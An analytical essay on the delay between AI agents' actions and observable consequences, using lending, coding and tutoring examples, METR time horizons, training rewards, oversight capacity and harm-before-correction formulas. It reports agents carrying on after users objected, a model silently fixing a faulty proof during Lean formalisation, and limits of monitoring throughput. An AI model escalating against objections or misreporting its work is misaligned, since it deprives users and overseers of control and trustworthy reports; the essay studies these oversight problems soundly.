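# The delay between an AI agent's actions and their observable consequences

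## Actions, effects and the time between them

Consequence delay is the time from an AI agent's action to the moment when someone able to act on the outcome can observe it. The delay can be much longer than the action itself. For example, an agent that handles loan applications may take three seconds to approve a loan, and the borrower may stop paying eight months later. Until then, the approval looks like any other, so the people who run the agent have no bad result to learn from, and the agent keeps approving loans in the same way.

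Human loan officers face the same delay, but software now acts in many more places. Anthropic, which sells such software, describes the change in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). A couple of years earlier, most people could use AI models only as chatbots that answered questions; current products write and run code, manage files and complete tasks that span several applications. Unlike a chatbot, whose mistakes affect the world through the person who reads them, an agent can act on its own mistakes.

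The delay can vary widely, as three hypothetical examples show. A lending agent mistakenly approves some small loans, and the borrowers default months later. A coding agent that maintains a company's software opens an access permission on a file store to get a test to run, but never closes it, and an intruder eventually finds it. A study assistant writes out full solutions to a pupil's mathematics homework, the pupil copies them, and the effect shows in the summer exam.

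### Agents, actions and effects

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can carry out complex tasks adaptively, use tools and interact with its environment to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes a Singaporean governance framework, according to which there is no consensus on what defines an agent, only some common features, such as a degree of independent planning and action over several steps towards a user's goal. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes single agents from "agentic AI", a term it generally uses for several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over extended periods. A delay can follow the actions of either.

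Typical actions, according to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), include fetching information from a website or clicking a button on the user's behalf. The software through which an agent does such things goes by the name of "tools". Researchers who train agents write the whole exchange as a sequence. In the notation of Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, it is

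$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T)$$

where $o_0$ is the task, each $a_t$ is an action (a tool call or a final reply) and each later $o_t$ is an observation, meaning whatever the environment returns after the previous action. A plain written answer therefore counts as an action, which brings in the study assistant.

An observation in this technical sense is easy to mistake for a consequence. When the lending agent approves a loan, the observation is a line confirming that the database has stored the approval. The line is accurate and arrives within a second, but it doesn't show whether the borrower will repay the loan.

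*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents' actions, gives a strict definition of "effect". It divides the state of the world into a part internal to the agent and an external part, which includes financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties, legal commitments and security permissions. An action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities for the next state of at least one external component, compared with doing nothing, and the agent alone cannot undo the change freely and immediately. Internal reasoning does not count as a side effect.

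The definition's comparison with doing nothing is worth keeping, but the rest is too narrow for questions of delay. It covers only changes one time step ahead, so it includes the new entry in the lender's ledger but not the default in November. It also covers only the components named in a contract, which is unlikely to include what a pupil understands about algebra. In the wider sense, an effect is any change in the world outside the agent that would not have happened without the action, however late it comes.

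### From action to correction

Four events follow one another: the agent acts, the effect occurs, someone detects it, and someone corrects the agent. Effect delay is the time from the action to the effect. Detection delay runs from the effect to the moment someone notices it and traces it to the action. Response delay runs from detection to a change in the agent's behaviour. If $t_A$, $t_E$ and $t_D$ are the times of action, effect and detection, then

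$$\text{consequence delay} = (t_E - t_A) + (t_D - t_E) = t_D - t_A$$

with effect delay in the first bracket and detection delay in the second. Invented dates for the three agents make this concrete.

| | Action | Effect | Detection | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending agent | 3 March: approves a loan | 10 November: the borrower defaults | 15 January: an analyst traces a run of defaults to the agent's approvals | 1 February: the lender tightens the agent's instructions |
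| Coding agent | 3 March: opens a permission and leaves it open | 3 March: outsiders can read the file store | 20 August: an engineer looking into a theft of files finds the permission | 21 August: the company bars the agent from changing permissions |
| Study assistant | 3 March: writes out a full solution | 10 June: the pupil cannot solve a similar problem in the exam | 5 September: a teacher going over the results learns how the pupil revised | 12 September: the school limits the assistant to hints |

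Detection requires finding the cause of an effect as well as noticing it. The lender knows about the November default within days, but careful lenders have defaults too, so one bad loan proves little about the agent. The analyst finds the cause only after comparing a batch of approvals. Correction applies to the agent, not the damage, so the coding agent's response delay ends on 21 August even if the company never gets its files back.

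The owners of the lending agent and the coding agent both go months without learning the outcome, but for different reasons. The lending agent has a long effect delay. On 4 March there was no default for an auditor to find. An auditor could have found a badly reasoned approval, but that would only have been grounds for predicting a default. The coding agent has an effect delay of zero and a long detection delay. The file store was open from the first minute, and anyone who checked the settings that afternoon would have seen it. In the definition of consequence delay, the moment someone "can" observe the outcome is meant in a practical sense, so the delay continues for as long as nobody looks.

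The delay in the study assistant case is harder to divide because the division depends on what counts as the effect. A poor exam answer occurs in June, but the pupil's failure to learn the method had occurred by the next morning, and a five-minute quiz would have exposed it. The total time from action to detection is six months either way, but the advice to the school would differ, because more frequent checks can shorten a detection delay but cannot bring forward an effect that has not happened yet.

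Engineers who study delay from the agent's side have less need to divide it into parts. In *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) split the lag in a control system into observation delay (before the current state reaches the agent), inference delay (while the agent computes an action) and execution delay (before the action takes effect). Drawing on earlier work, they note that only the total matters for the agent's decisions, and they treat all three as one. That suits a simulated robot that must act on information up to 20 time steps old. A bank or a software company needs to know the separate delays as well as the total, because it has to decide whether to spend money on inspection or on more caution before the agent acts.

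### How developers train agents

Much of an agent's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, which Bengio and colleagues describe as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs that led to a high numerical reward more probable.

The reward can come from people or from the results of the agent's actions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters score the model's outputs or say which of two they prefer, and their judgements supply the reward. In outcome-based training, the reward depends on the result of the agent's actions, often one that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, points out that the reward then appears only once the run is complete. Ren and colleagues likewise give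 one reward when the interaction ends and zero for everything before it.

When an agent receives a single reward at the end of a task, developers often have it attempt the task several times and compare the results. This is enough to rank a successful attempt above the failures, but *TRACE* notes that it cannot separate the useful tool calls from the redundant or harmful ones within one attempt. If the coding agent fixes the bug and passes the tests but also opens the file store along the way, the whole run receives full reward, including the step that opened the file store.

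An episode is the stretch of activity over which training adds up reward. In *AgentJet* (2026), which describes a system for training agents, an episode is the complete execution of a task, during which the agent may call tools and change things outside itself many times before any reward arrives. Training on human preferences has traditionally used much shorter episodes, which start with one prompt and end after one response, according to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025).

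Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, warns that "episode" can mean two things. The "intuitive episode" is a natural-looking unit that developers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The "incentivized episode" is the span of time over which training actually pressures the model to care about consequences. The two can differ, and finding out whether they do requires examining the details of the training process. The incentivized episode can't be longer than the training run, however. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, a consequence that takes more than six months to occur can't influence it, because the consequence would come after the last update to the model.

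If the lending agent's episode ends when it files its decision, a default eight months later does not affect its reward. Developers can instead base the reward on a prediction of the outcome. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that rewards a model now for actions that look likely to raise profits in the long run. A human rater who scores a loan approval on the day it is made does much the same, so the rating depends on how well the rater can predict whether the loan will be repaid.

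The episode limits which consequences can directly shape training, but it doesn't determine what goal the model learns. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model could still learn to pursue gold coins over all time, since that goal might earn the same reward.

### What human review consists of

People are the other main check on an agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe human oversight as the means by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system's actions. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a person may set the goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch the agent's activity, step in during execution, inspect the finished product or investigate an incident. Approval and confirmation come before the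 action, while an investigation usually can't start until somebody has detected the incident.

Bengio and colleagues use "human in the loop" in its strict sense, for arrangements in which people review and approve actions before the system carries them out. With current agents, the reviewer is often the user. Mitchell and colleagues write that this user, while trying to get their own work done, also has to grant permissions, check the agent's choices for accuracy, judge whether its steps are safe and foresee what might follow from them. For the coding agent, all this could come down to answering an on-screen prompt about whether the agent may change the settings of a file store. The engineer can see the command and the agent's stated reason for it, but not the theft in August.

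*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer chains of them, and recommends human decisions at points chosen according to the risk, sensitivity and reversibility of the action. Between those points, a person may monitor the agent while it works, review a batch of its actions together, or use another AI system to help with the checking. What these checks can achieve depends on when they happen. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes the exchange as "notification rather than control" if the agent has already done something irreversible before it asks.

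In post-deployment monitoring, developers and governments track how an agent performs, gather feedback from users and fix the problems they find. Someone who approves an agent's actions in March can only forecast a default in November or a bad exam in June. Monitoring can catch such effects when they occur, provided that someone is still looking and the records still connect the effect to the agent.

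### Delay and the length of the task

Task duration is how long a task takes, measured either in a skilled person's working time or in the agent's running time. It is a more familiar measure than delay. The research organisation METR, for example, tracks progress in AI by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Writers on safety often conflate duration and delay. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists delayed and hard-to-attribute harm among the problems of "long-horizon autonomy", meaning plans that span minutes, hours or days. It contrasts these with single-turn exchanges, where it treats errors as immediately observable.

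The study assistant is a counterexample because it gives one reply to one question, yet the error stays hidden for six months. Conversely, an agent might work for two days to make a program run faster, and anyone could check the result that evening by timing the program.

The claim at issue is that consequence delay is a better guide to the safety of an action than task duration is. It allows for other dangers, such as an agent wiping a database beyond recovery, which does immediate damage. But if a company could learn only one number about an action before letting an agent take it, then on this claim it should ask how long it will be before the outcome can be observed, rather than how long the agent will work.

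## Why the delay differs from the length of the task

People have measured task duration more than delay. The best-known figures come from METR, whose "time horizon" is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that would take a human expert two hours. Neither this measure nor the agent's running time determines when anyone will learn whether the work was any good.

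### What METR's time horizon measures

The method is set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR has over a hundred tasks, and for most of them it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the work, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The agent makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

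$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which it gives 0.8.

The curve averages over large differences between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes succeeded every time at roughly a third of the tasks and failed every time at another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the remaining third.

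Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The highest entry is 16 hours or more, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR added it in May 2026 with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less, according to a progress report by METR (2026). When METR enlarged the suite, it acknowledged that the newest models still failed at relatively few of the tasks (METR, 2026).

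The estimates were already rough. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. In a list of the measure's limits for METR, a main contributor to the original paper adds that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. He also warns that not every task shorter than a model's 50% horizon should be delegated to it, because some work is hard to verify or needs a success rate of 98% or more.

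METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take humans, though people often read it as the length of time an agent can work alone. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, and that the exact time varies with the provider and the set-up. The same task can therefore take a human and an agent very different amounts of time, and neither duration determines the delay before its consequences appear. Suppose a human loan officer needs forty minutes for a file that a lending agent handles in three seconds. Whichever of them approves the loan on 3 March, the borrower defaults on 10 November.

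### Cotra's effective horizon length

An older concept, the "effective horizon length", comes closer to consequence delay. It is the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given confidence whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. The term appears in Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that forecast how much computing power it would take to train very capable AI. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes the definition and calls Cotra's discussion of horizons the first in the literature that its authors know of.

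Cotra lists several factors that can raise this amount. True measures of success may arrive rarely, and the substitutes for them may be noisy or biased. Chance may strongly affect what follows an action. Some kinds of input may be very rare but very important. The time a single action's consequences take to play out is also one of these factors.

A calculation with invented numbers separates that ingredient from the others. Suppose the lender rewrites its agent's instructions in the hope of cutting defaults from 4% to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, it needs roughly

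$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.04 \times 0.96 + 0.03 \times 0.97)}{(0.04 - 0.03)^2} \approx 5{,}300$$

loans under each version. A large bank could approve that many in a week, and would then wait most of a year for the defaults. If borrowers defaulted within a day, the bank would get its answer far sooner but would still need all 10,600 loans. Chance determines how many loans the bank must compare, while the borrowers determine how long it waits.

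The units of the effective horizon length are confusing. "How much data" suggests a number of examples, but Cotra measures it in "subjective seconds", one of which is roughly the amount of experience that a person processes in a second. Her estimate of the computation needed for training has the form

$$\text{total computation} = F \cdot H \cdot K P^{\alpha}$$

where $F$ is the computation a model uses per subjective second, $H$ is the effective horizon length and $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of data points that a model with $P$ parameters needs. The units only work out if $H$ is in subjective seconds per data point, and it takes some effort to get from the verbal definition to that.

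An agent's subjective time differs from calendar time. In the simulated businesses researchers use to test agents, a year can pass in minutes. A real borrower might take eight months to default, however little time the model spends thinking about the loan.

### Long work with a quick check

Mathematical tasks of similar length can have very different delays. A proof is right or wrong as soon as it is written, so the effect delay is zero and the whole delay is in detection. How long detection takes depends on who or what checks the proof.

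In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of roughly 10,000 agents working at once found the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another OpenAI model then spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and verifying it. When OpenAI announced the result three days after the agents had finished, the Lean check already gave mathematicians confidence in it, according to Quanta Magazine.

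A month later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that the average result used about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest had to wait for human readers to check them, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts typically need months or even years to review a major result.

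Some errors surfaced much sooner. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. The folder of one withdrawn paper is dated 18 September. If the model wrote it that day, the error went unnoticed for 19 days, only one of them after the paper's release.

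The quick discovery of that error is little guide to how soon errors in the remaining manuscripts will be found, because a wrong proof looks the same as a correct one until someone reads it closely. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the unformalised majority. It also reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts in his field and told New Scientist that seven seemed notable and only one had a Lean check.

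A Lean check establishes the formal theorem, but the written proof that people read may still be wrong, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a true statement about a cubic polynomial with a faulty proof, which factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the model corrected the factorisation without saying so and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

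Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. At one step, the bound claimed in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code uses five, which makes it weaker. They conclude that the Lean code can't be used to confirm the paper, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen himself thinks that the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

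The same effort produced a theorem that a computer could confirm within a day and a paper that mathematicians were still trying to follow two months later. Together with the coding and lending agents, the theorem and the paper cover all four combinations of short or long task duration (here the agent's running time) and short or long consequence delay.

| | Outcome visible within a day | Outcome visible after months |
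|---|---|---|
| **Agent runs for seconds or minutes** | The coding agent edits a function, and a test fails a minute later | The lending agent approves a loan in three seconds, and the borrower defaults eight months later |
| **Agents run for days** | The Navier–Stokes theorem: 88 hours of work, then 17 hours to formalise and check it | The written Navier–Stokes proof: a product of the same effort, still under study after two months |

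Lean shortened the delay for the theorem because there was already something to find, which is not true of the loan. Even for a finished proof, the delay depends on who has access to it. In late October OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca* reports that Lean had confirmed the company's new results. But Hindustan Times writes that OpenAI was keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, and that the committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it.

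### Why benchmarks favour quick outcomes

All of METR's tasks belong in the left column of the table. METR designs them to be self-contained, with clear success criteria that a program can evaluate. This is necessary in practice because one evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one to two weeks, even though the runs could in theory finish in about a day.

METR could not keep to that schedule if a task had an eight-month delay. It published its figure for GPT-5 in August 2025. If the score had depended on whether borrowers repaid their loans, the result would have arrived in April 2026. By then, METR had already added three newer models from the GPT-5 series to its chart.

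Training has the same effect. According to AI Futures Project, developers concentrate on tasks that are easy to grade and cheap to run. It gives founding a company, leading a political campaign and fighting a war as examples of work that takes years. An AI in a data centre can't practise any of these a billion times a day. Tasks that can be graded quickly and automatically can be used for training as well as testing, and the METR author's list of limits gives this as a reason why it is hard to build gradable tests that don't overestimate real-world performance.

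The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* says that "benchmark bias" distorts METR's measure. It argues that problems with known, checkable solution criteria tend to be easier than other problems, and that models do unusually well on them because developers can train on those criteria. In the comments, defenders of METR replied that messier tasks show a similar trend over time, even though agents perform worse on them. In follow-up work, METR also found roughly exponential growth in other domains, at different absolute levels.

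These replies support the claim that capabilities are growing steadily, but they provide little evidence about delay, because someone could still verify the results of the messier tasks soon after the agent stopped. Benchmark makers can include harder cases if they are willing to wait for expert review, as First Proof did with ten research-level mathematics problems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents its attempts, OpenAI acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without such review. Ten problems are a small set compared with METR's hundred-odd tasks with six attempts at each.

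Quick grading also limits which consequences of a task count toward the score. The critical essay describes a task in METR's suite in which the agent must create a web server at a given address. A program can confirm at once that the server responds. If the agent also left an access permission open, as the coding agent did, the task would still appear to have a fast, clear outcome unless the test also checked for that.

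### Where duration is a fair proxy

A defender of task duration could accept all this and reply that long tasks outside the laboratory usually have late consequences too. Someone who knows that an agent will work on a project for three months can guess that the results will come late. Duration is easier to estimate than delay, so a rough correlation between the two might be good enough.

Part of this reply is sound. Suppose an agent works for a time $L$, people learn the outcome a further time $D$ after it finishes, and nothing they see in the meantime tells them how the work is going. An action at time $a$ after the start then has

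$$\text{consequence delay} = (L - a) + D$$

In the Navier–Stokes case, $L$ was 88 hours and $D$ for the theorem was 17 hours. A mistake in the first hour could have gone unnoticed for about 105 hours, most of which was the task itself. Duration is a good guide here because $D$ is small compared with $L$. It is also a good guide where $D$ grows with $L$, as it probably does for founding a company or running a political campaign. Large projects tend to involve more people, and it tends to take longer to see whether they succeeded.

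But the formula assumes that nobody learns anything before the task ends. METR's own example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. An agent may spend days on such a task and still see the results of most of its actions within minutes, in which case the task's duration overstates the delay.

The length of the lending agent's task doesn't indicate how long the delay will be. $L$ is three seconds, while $D$ is more than ten months, because the analyst doesn't trace the defaults to the agent until 15 January. A bank that reserved its closest scrutiny for long-running jobs would not apply it to any of these approvals. The same policy would also exclude the study assistant's single reply.

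METR's data can't show how common such cases are. Every task in the suite has a small $D$, so duration accounts for nearly all of the delay by construction. To find out how well duration predicts delay in lending or teaching, someone would have to record both for a sample of ordinary work, including work that nobody can grade quickly.

Task length $L$ will become a worse proxy for the delay as agents get faster, because faster agents reduce $L$ without changing how long borrowers take to default. Similarly, the average manuscript in OpenAI's October release took the equivalent of three hours of computing, and if the next model needs only ten minutes, referees will still take just as long to read each manuscript.

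## How much harm builds up before the first correction

Suppose the lending agent approves 500 loans a day, and the lender learns how each one turned out 120 days later. Once the agent has run for four months, the lender always has 60,000 loans on its books whose outcome it doesn't know. These are outstanding actions: the agent has already taken them, but nobody has observed their outcomes yet. If the agent acts at a rate $r$ and the consequence delay is $D$, then

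$$\text{outstanding actions} = r \times D$$

The formula includes the delay but not the task duration, and the delay can vary from loan to loan. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) studies a learner that makes one decision per time step and gets feedback later, and counts the missing results in the same way. If the delays vary at random and independently of one another, the expected number of missing results never exceeds the average delay in time steps. The paper's bound on the expected peak is only slightly higher, at about 61,700 loans over a year for this lender. The peak could be much higher if the delays lengthened together, for example because the analysts who trace defaults fell behind.

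### From delay to losses

Now suppose a change to the agent's instructions introduces a fault. From that day, a share $p$ of its actions is flawed, and each flawed action costs $h$. Nothing improves until someone observes the outcome of the first flawed actions, which takes $D$, and changes the agent's behaviour, which takes the response delay $R$. Meanwhile the agent acts $r(D+R)$ times, so

$$\text{harm before correction} = r \times p \times h \times (D + R)$$

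If the agent wrongly grants 0.2% of its 500 daily loans, or one a day, and the lender loses $2,000 on each, the fault costs $2,000 a day. The first two rows below assume the lender fixes the agent on the day it learns of the problem. The last row uses the invented dates from the first section, in which an analyst traces the defaults after 318 days and the lender changes the instructions 17 days later.

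| Correction after | Loans approved meanwhile | Wrongly granted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1,500 | 3 | $6,000 |
| 120 days | 60,000 | 120 | $240,000 |
| 335 days | 167,500 | 335 | $670,000 |

The agent is equally accurate in all three rows. In the last row, the 17 days of response alone cost $34,000, more than five times the total loss in the first row.

If the 120 days are all effect delay, the lender has lost very little of the $240,000 when it makes the correction. Only the earliest bad loan has gone into default. The others are still among the 60,000 outstanding and will default over the next four months, even though the agent now works properly. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, stopping the source of harm may leave its earlier consequences in place. A software company has more options. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier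 AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a quarantine in which the company traces everything an agent has contributed since its last clean baseline, pulls it from every build and rechecks it. How much a company can recover this way depends on the undo window, the period in which it can still reverse an effect at an acceptable cost.

The formula also assumes that a flawed action does a fixed amount of harm. A file store that the coding agent leaves open can do more damage the longer it stays open. If each open permission costs $c$ a day until the company closes them all at time $D+R$, the total is

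$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times r \times p \times c \times (D+R)^2$$

If each day adds one forgotten permission, and each one costs $10 a day, the total loss is $45 after 3 days and $72,000 after 120 days. A delay 40 times as long causes 1,600 times as much harm.

The response delay isn't fixed either, because a serious fault can overwhelm the people handling it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies report the time from an agent's action to a monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a remedy. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, the first two steps took 18 minutes and the last took two and a half hours.

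Pistillo and colleagues also infer from Anthropic's figures that agents on its most-used internal platform produce 50 to 100 million transcripts (activity records) a week. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 of these, and people review about 50, almost always within a week. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewers would need 100 weeks to clear them at that pace. Staff could presumably work faster in an emergency, as they acknowledge, but $R$ would still grow when the agents were doing the most damage.

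### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used a similar combination of harm and delay to define when an AI system's mistakes are tolerable. He called a situation "low-stakes" if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, and care instead about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. He wanted to study how to give a system a good objective without also having to solve the problem of rare catastrophes.

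In the formal version, the system makes $T$ decisions in a row. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and is aligned, meaning that it acts as people want, at every later step. The stake $\rho$ is an upper bound on the difference in $U_t$ between any two outputs. The latency $k$ is the number of steps needed for retraining, so developers can train the system on all data up to step $t$ before it makes decision $t+k$. The goal is

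$$\text{utility of an aligned system} - \text{utility achieved} \le O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

where $O$ means "up to a constant factor".

The product $\rho k$ is the most damage the system can do before retraining. It follows from the harm formula if every action is flawed ($p = 1$), each causes the largest possible loss ($h = \rho$), and the delay is counted in decisions, so that $k = r(D+R)$. If no loan can lose more than $2,000, $\rho k$ is $3 million for a lender that corrects after 3 days and $120 million for one that corrects after 120. Both figures are 500 times the losses in the table because they assume that every loan is bad. A lender with $50 million in capital would survive the first loss but not the second. $\rho k$ must therefore be small compared with everything at stake, because a good long-run average doesn't help a lender that has gone bankrupt.

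The bound grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so four times as many decisions only double the permitted shortfall, and the permitted loss per decision shrinks. However, $T$ decisions can never lose more than $\rho T$, and ignoring the constant factor, Christiano's bound improves on that only when $T$ exceeds $k^2$. At 500 loans a day, reaching that point takes about 12 years with a 3-day delay and nearly 20,000 years with a 120-day delay.

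A better bound exists for some learning problems. Suppose each outcome arrives $k$ decisions late. Joulani and colleagues build on an older method that runs $k+1$ copies of a learning algorithm in rotation, so that each copy gets its feedback before its next turn. Each copy makes only $T/(k+1)$ decisions. If a learner without delay falls short of the best fixed strategy by at most $c\sqrt{T}$, the copies together fall short by at most

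$$(k+1) \times c\sqrt{\frac{T}{k+1}} = c\sqrt{(k+1)\,T}$$

A delay 40 times as long then raises the bound only about sixfold. The method needs a learner with a proven guarantee, which neural networks generally lack. Christiano admits this gap in his argument but expects neural networks to behave similarly in practice.

This bound allows for outcomes that shift in the worst possible way. When outcomes follow a stable random pattern, Joulani and colleagues show that delay adds to the shortfall instead of multiplying it. According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), the added term then depends on the number of missing observations and doesn't grow with the length of the run. A lender with stable customers therefore loses money to the delay roughly once, while one whose fraudsters keep changing tactics may lose money to it repeatedly. But a better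 learning algorithm can't reduce the harm before the first correction, because it has no outcomes to learn from yet.

### When the outcome takes years

If developers train on real outcomes, the wait for those outcomes adds to $k$. A lender that retrains its agent every day has a latency of 500 decisions from retraining and another 60,000 from waiting for defaults. Retraining twice as often would cut the total by less than half a percent.

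Christiano first assumes that developers can compute $U_t$ exactly. He then concedes that they can't, partly because the best decision may depend on facts about which no feedback arrives for years. He settles for the weaker goal of doing as well as an aligned system in expectation, rather than in every possible course of events.

Training on expectations keeps $k$ small, but it makes the system depend on the quality of someone's judgement. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, extend the bound to

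$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T)$$

where $\varepsilon'$ bounds the share of decisions that the system still gets wrong after training. The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, however often developers retrain. In their hypothetical example, an AI research agent works in an offline data centre, and developers retrain it on the verdicts of debates about whether its answers and actions are right. This spares them the wait to see whether the research holds up, but leaves them exposed to any errors that the debates consistently miss.

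The lender faces the same trade-off. Suppose a reviewer's judgements let it remove 90% of the fault after 3 days. It loses $6,000 in those 3 days and $200 a day afterwards. If it instead waits 120 days for actual defaults and then removes the whole fault, it loses $240,000 but nothing afterwards. Acting on the judgements costs less in total for a little over three years. The lender would lose even less if it acted on the judgements first and removed the rest of the fault when the defaults came in.

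### Abrupt and irreversible harm

If an agent deletes a company's only copy of its customer records, noticing within a second saves no more of them than noticing after a month. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for how early a detector catches a misbehaving agent, gives the example of a flag at step 4 of 20 that prevents 80% of the harmful later actions. This fits the harm formula if every step does equal damage, but the flag would come too late if the agent deleted the records at step 3.

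Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, make the objection precise. They work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, and their numbers are illustrative. In their model, irreversible events occur at a rate $\Lambda$ that depends only on what the agent is able to do. The probability of at least one such event within a time $t$ is

$$1 - e^{-\Lambda t}$$

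whatever monitoring the operator uses. At a rate of one event per 1,000 days, the risk over a year is about 31%, whether someone checks every second or every month. Only taking the dangerous action out of the agent's reach lowers it.

The result follows almost directly from the assumption that the act takes no time and that monitoring can't affect its rate, and Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge how much it depends on this assumption. If a payment takes a day to become final, a monitor has a day to catch it. They classify this settlement delay as prevention because someone has to build it in beforehand.

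*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of incidents, includes failures that users could see but had no time to stop. Among less autonomous agents, however, the most common problem was that the agent carried on or escalated after the user objected (25 of 42 cases). A faster way to stop the agent could have helped in those cases.

Christiano's setting excludes abrupt catastrophes by requiring $\rho$ to be small. Buhl and colleagues accept that this condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. Among other measures, they suggest judging candidate actions before the agent carries them out.

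A company can't judge how worrying an action is by its delay alone. An action with a 120-day delay that wastes $1 per mistake is less worrying than one with a 3-day delay that loses $2,000 per mistake. Delay is a good way to compare actions only when they do similar amounts of harm, or when something caps the harm any one of them can do.

### Slow effects with early warnings

A long effect delay can also be an advantage. If a borrower misses a payment on day 30 and would default on day 120, the lender has 90 days to offer easier terms. The lender may also realise that something is wrong with the agent. Correcting the agent on day 30 would limit the loss to $60,000 instead of $240,000, and easier terms might reduce it further. But a few missed payments are weaker evidence than a run of defaults, so the lender risks reacting to chance.

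Maintenance engineers plan around a similar margin, the "P-F interval", which Maintenance World (2013) defines as the time from detecting a potential failure to the actual failure. For an agent, the condition is that

$$\text{time to first usable warning} + R < \text{effect delay}$$

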